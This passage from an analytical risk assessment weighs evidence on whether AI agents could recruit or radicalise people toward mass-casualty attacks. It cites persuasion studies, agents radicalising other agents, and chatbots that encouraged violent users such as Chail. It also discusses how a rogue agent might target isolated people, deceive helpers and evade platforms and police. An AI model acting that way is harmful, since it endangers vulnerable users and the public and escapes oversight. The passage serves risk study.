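Beliefs can also change without any change in support for violence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with an AI reduced their belief by about seven points but had no effect on their support for political violence. That support was already very low, so it had little room to fall. A recruiter would have had plenty of room to raise it, but the researchers did not try to.

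The study that comes closest to measuring radicalisation, *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), tested AI agents rather than people. Some agents tried to make others more extreme. After about ten turns, the targets' support for violent protest was slightly higher than in a control group, and they became more willing to go to war. Language models often go along with whatever a conversation suggests, so the result is weak evidence about people. It is more relevant to whether one rogue agent could draw others into a campaign.

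So the experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions, but they give almost no reason to think it can often turn peaceful people into killers. They also cannot rule out that it sometimes would. If researchers had followed all 6,923 participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and none had become violent, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 2,300. A recruiter able to reach millions of people could find attackers even if the rate were far lower.

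### Chatbots accused of encouraging violence

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen, is the clearest because it went through a criminal court. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The court heard messages he had exchanged with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later assured him that he could succeed.

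The evidence therefore shows that the chatbot encouraged Chail, but not whether this affected what he did. Chail was psychotic, and he had already applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve in the last few weeks, but it did not give him the idea. He also wanted to kill only one person.

The later cases rest more on allegations. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Some of the conversations are public because Soelberg had posted videos of them, but the estate must still prove that he would not have killed her without the chatbot.

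Other cases are sometimes described as AI encouraging violence, but with less evidence. OpenAI missed a warning before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, but this does not show that ChatGPT urged anyone to attack. The accusation against the Montreal teenager concerns help with planning, not an AI talking him into an attack.

In each of these cases the user approached the chatbot, and no AI system picked out a stranger and tried to recruit him. The cases are better evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone who is already disturbed or angry than that it can create a wish to kill.

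### Finding people who are already willing

An agent may not need to persuade anyone if it can find the few people who already want to attack. Finding them would enlarge the pool only if they would not have attempted an attack without the agent.

Latent attackers are hard to identify because most people who voice extreme views never act on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 latent attackers are hidden among 330,000 people with extreme beliefs, and that software classifies people correctly 99% of the time. It would flag nearly all of the 30, but also about 3,300 people who would never attack, so only about one in 110 of those flagged would be a real prospect. An AI agent could try to befriend everyone flagged, which a human recruiter could not do.

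The same software would be less useful to the police, who cannot put 3,300 people under close surveillance. When a recruiter picks the wrong person, the result is a wasted conversation or, at worst, a report to the authorities. However, undercover police could pose as ideal recruits, as the FBI did with the Islamic State's planners, and an AI agent looking for the most promising people would probably find these impostors.

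There is little direct evidence that AI is good at this kind of search. CSIS expects extremists to tailor propaganda to people's grievances and psychological profiles, and cites a report that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots. Neither shows that software can tell a future attacker from someone who only talks about violence. But searching for willing people seems more plausible than mass persuasion because it doesn't require changing what anyone wants, and the Islamic State's planners mostly got their American recruits this way.

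### Keeping a wavering person committed

Most people who start a long project give up, but steady support from a chatbot might keep more of them going. CSIS describes how a chatbot could act as a recruiter, mentor or confidant, answering questions, validating grievances and encouraging commitment over long periods. CSIS thinks this could matter most for isolated people, who may have nobody else to talk to.

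The effect could be large for difficult attacks. By the survey estimates Righetti used, an agent that kept a science graduate working for twelve months instead of three would raise that person's chance of success in the laboratory almost ninefold, even if it gave no technical help. An agent that kept someone interested through the first month would add a person to the pool as Righetti defines it.

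But an experiment on political attitudes suggests that AI is better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident. If the same holds for extremists, a chatbot would struggle to strengthen the resolve of someone who is wavering. It might do better by weakening his reasons for stopping, since those are convictions too.

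Political opinions are a poor proxy for a secret plan that someone has shared with only one confidant. The participants in the experiments also had friends, families and news to moderate their views, and an isolated person may have much less of that. Chail messaged his chatbot for about three weeks and then acted, which at least fits the idea that an approving companion can help someone persist. Better evidence would probably be most valuable for this route, because the people concerned have already chosen violence and the agent only has to stop them from changing their minds.

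### Paid and deceived helpers

An agent could also try to hide the purpose of the work from the people helping it, as those behind the 2024 parcel fires may have done. Helpers who were deceived would not be part of the pool of willing attackers, so the intention to attack would have to come from the agent or from whoever started it.

Russia's sabotage campaign shows that strangers will do criminal jobs for money without knowing who is paying, and in the Zurich experiment AI accounts deceived people who had no reason to be suspicious. No known mass-casualty plot has combined the two. An AI agent attempting this would also need money and a way to check that people had done the work.

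Each additional helper raises the chance that someone becomes suspicious. If each had a 20% chance of working out that something was wrong and telling the police, there would be a 33% chance that none of five helpers reported the plot, and an 11% chance that none of ten did. The 20% figure is invented, and the chance of a report would presumably be much higher for the most dangerous tasks. This route is therefore most plausible for small errands supporting someone else's plot, and least plausible as a complete substitute for a willing attacker.

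### If agents doubled the number of extremists

Righetti's belief funnel can show how much AI agents would have to achieve through persuasion. Its middle values imply that about 27,000 Americans support a violent version of a belief that could justify an epidemic, and that someone in the country tries to start an epidemic about once a decade. Suppose AI agents persuaded another 27,000 people to hold the same views.

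| How often the new extremists act, compared with the old ones | Attempts per year | Average gap between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No new extremists | 0.1 | 10 years |
| As often | 0.2 | 5 years |
| A tenth as often | 0.11 | 9 years |
| A hundredth as often | 0.101 | 9.9 years |

Doubling the number of extremists doubles the number of attempts only in the second row. The lower rows are more likely if agents mainly change opinions, because someone persuaded by a chatbot is likely to hold extremist views less firmly than people who reached them through years of grievance and friendship. If the new views faded as fast as the opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, fewer than 4,000 of the 27,000 would still hold them after five to ten months.

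However, only about one in 60,000 existing extremists acts violently in a given year, so an agent that chose the right people to recruit and pressed them to act could produce recruits who are more dangerous than the average supporter. Far fewer than 27,000 of them would then be enough to double the number of attempts.

An agent would also struggle to win over 27,000 people unnoticed. If one conversation in 10,000 succeeded, it would need 270 million conversations, more than one for every American aged 15 to 64. It could instead target the 300,000 or so people who, in Righetti's middle estimate, already hold such a belief but reject violence, but it would have to convert about 9% of them. Nothing in the experiments or in the history of human recruitment suggests such a conversion rate is realistic for a cause as unpopular as human extinction.

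### Why a few recruits matter more when the pool is small

If the pool is as small as sceptics say, each new recruit increases the risk by a larger proportion. The next table assumes that agents recruit an average of one additional person a year worldwide who makes a serious attempt. The first two rows use the corrected and original versions of Righetti's estimates for attacks meant to cause an epidemic, and the third uses an invented number for a more common kind of attack.

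| Average pool without agents | With one recruit a year | Increase | Share of years with an empty pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 people | 1.24 | fivefold | falls from 79% to 29% |
| 2.6 people | 3.6 | 1.4-fold | falls from 7% to 3% |
| 100 people | 101 | 1% | stays near zero |

A single recruit a year would increase the pool of willing attackers fivefold if the sceptics are right about its size, but would make little difference if many people already want to attack.

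The absolute increase is the same in every row. If one willing person in 50 carries out a successful attack, as in the invented example that introduced the four-factor model, one more recruit a year adds one successful attack every 50 years, whatever the size of the pool. That would add an average of 200 deaths a year if each attack killed 10,000 people, which is small compared with the current worldwide toll of terrorism, and 20,000 a year if each killed a million.

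The sceptics' main argument about technical help therefore does not apply to recruitment. Advice from an AI system multiplies the risk from the existing pool, so the risk stays small if the pool is very small, whereas a recruiter adds people to the pool. With an average pool of 0.24 people and a 1 in 50 chance of success, we would expect an attack about once every 200 years. Doubling the chance of success would make that once a century, adding one recruit a year would make it once every 40 years, and doing both would make it once every 20 years.

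This assumes that recruits are as persistent and capable as people who came to the idea on their own, but the failures of the Islamic State's recruits make that doubtful. If recruits were a tenth as likely to succeed, one recruit a year would raise the number of attacks by about 40% instead of fivefold.

One recruit a year may also be an overestimate. But if agents spoke to 10 million people a year, they would need to convert only one of them. No experiment could detect or rule out a conversion rate that low, so sceptics need other reasons to think that agents would fail.

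### Failed propaganda, platforms and police

One such reason is that, as CSIS observes, "most propaganda fails" and many people who see extremist material reject it. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce but doesn't make its message more appealing, and extremist groups still put people off with their brutality and infighting. An AI agent that openly pursued mass death would have even more trouble persuading people than the Islamic State did.

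AI has also had less visible influence on the world than its laboratory results would suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these systems, but finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to its apparent lack of effect in the world than to the experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be difficult to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

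This is good evidence against the mass conversion in the funnel example, because somebody would probably have noticed tens of thousands of new extremists. It is much weaker evidence against one recruit a year. A campaign that persuaded one person in 10 million would be a political failure, and researchers measuring AI's effect on public opinion would not detect it.

Sceptics can also argue that outreach on that scale would attract attention. If an agent contacted 10 million people and one in 1,000 reported it, platforms and police would receive 10,000 reports. Meta says it has nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that platforms control access through identity checks and will probably tighten them as AI improves, so a persuasive system may never reach its intended audience.

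These defences would work well against a careless mass campaign, but less well against an agent that contacted few people and moved quickly to private channels. To find even one recruit, such an agent would have to persuade a much larger share of the people it contacted. It would also have to make first contact somewhere public, as the human planners did.

Detecting the agent might not stop it either, since there would be no human planner to arrest. Platforms could delete its accounts, but it could open new ones as long as it had a computer to run on. The police could still find and arrest its human recruits, whose phones would usually hold a good deal of evidence.

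### Talking people down

The same persuasive ability can work against extremism. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The journal later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Meagan Phelan, summarising it for the journal's publisher, describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say a reanalysis upholds their findings.

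A newer experiment by the same team, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), supports the original result. It randomly assigned 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-5.2, read one tailored message from the model, or chat about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the discussion, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the discussion, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

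In a companion experiment, belief fell about as much when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. This reliance on evidence may put a recruiter at a disadvantage, since the case for killing strangers is mainly moral and few facts support it. But a recruiter can invent facts, and people in the other experiments were bad at spotting false ones.

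Some of these beliefs are close to extremist ideology. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that the method also reduces belief in ideas that have long fed hatred of Jews. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents violence, and the people in these trials had volunteered for a survey. A committed extremist can refuse to have the conversation or choose a chatbot that agrees with him.

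Ordinary chatbots reach far more people than any rogue agent is likely to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Those users will include some potential attackers, and a chatbot that argues back might stop a few of them before anyone else knows they might attack.

How much that would offset recruitment depends on who the chatbots reach. If they dissuaded a quarter of all would-be attackers, an average pool of 0.24 people would lose 0.06 people a year, while a successful recruiter would add one. Even if the chatbots also dissuaded a quarter of the recruits, the pool would still be nearly four times its original size. To cancel out the recruiter, the chatbots would have to dissuade almost everyone it had recruited, and those people would have the least reason to ask an ordinary chatbot for its opinion.
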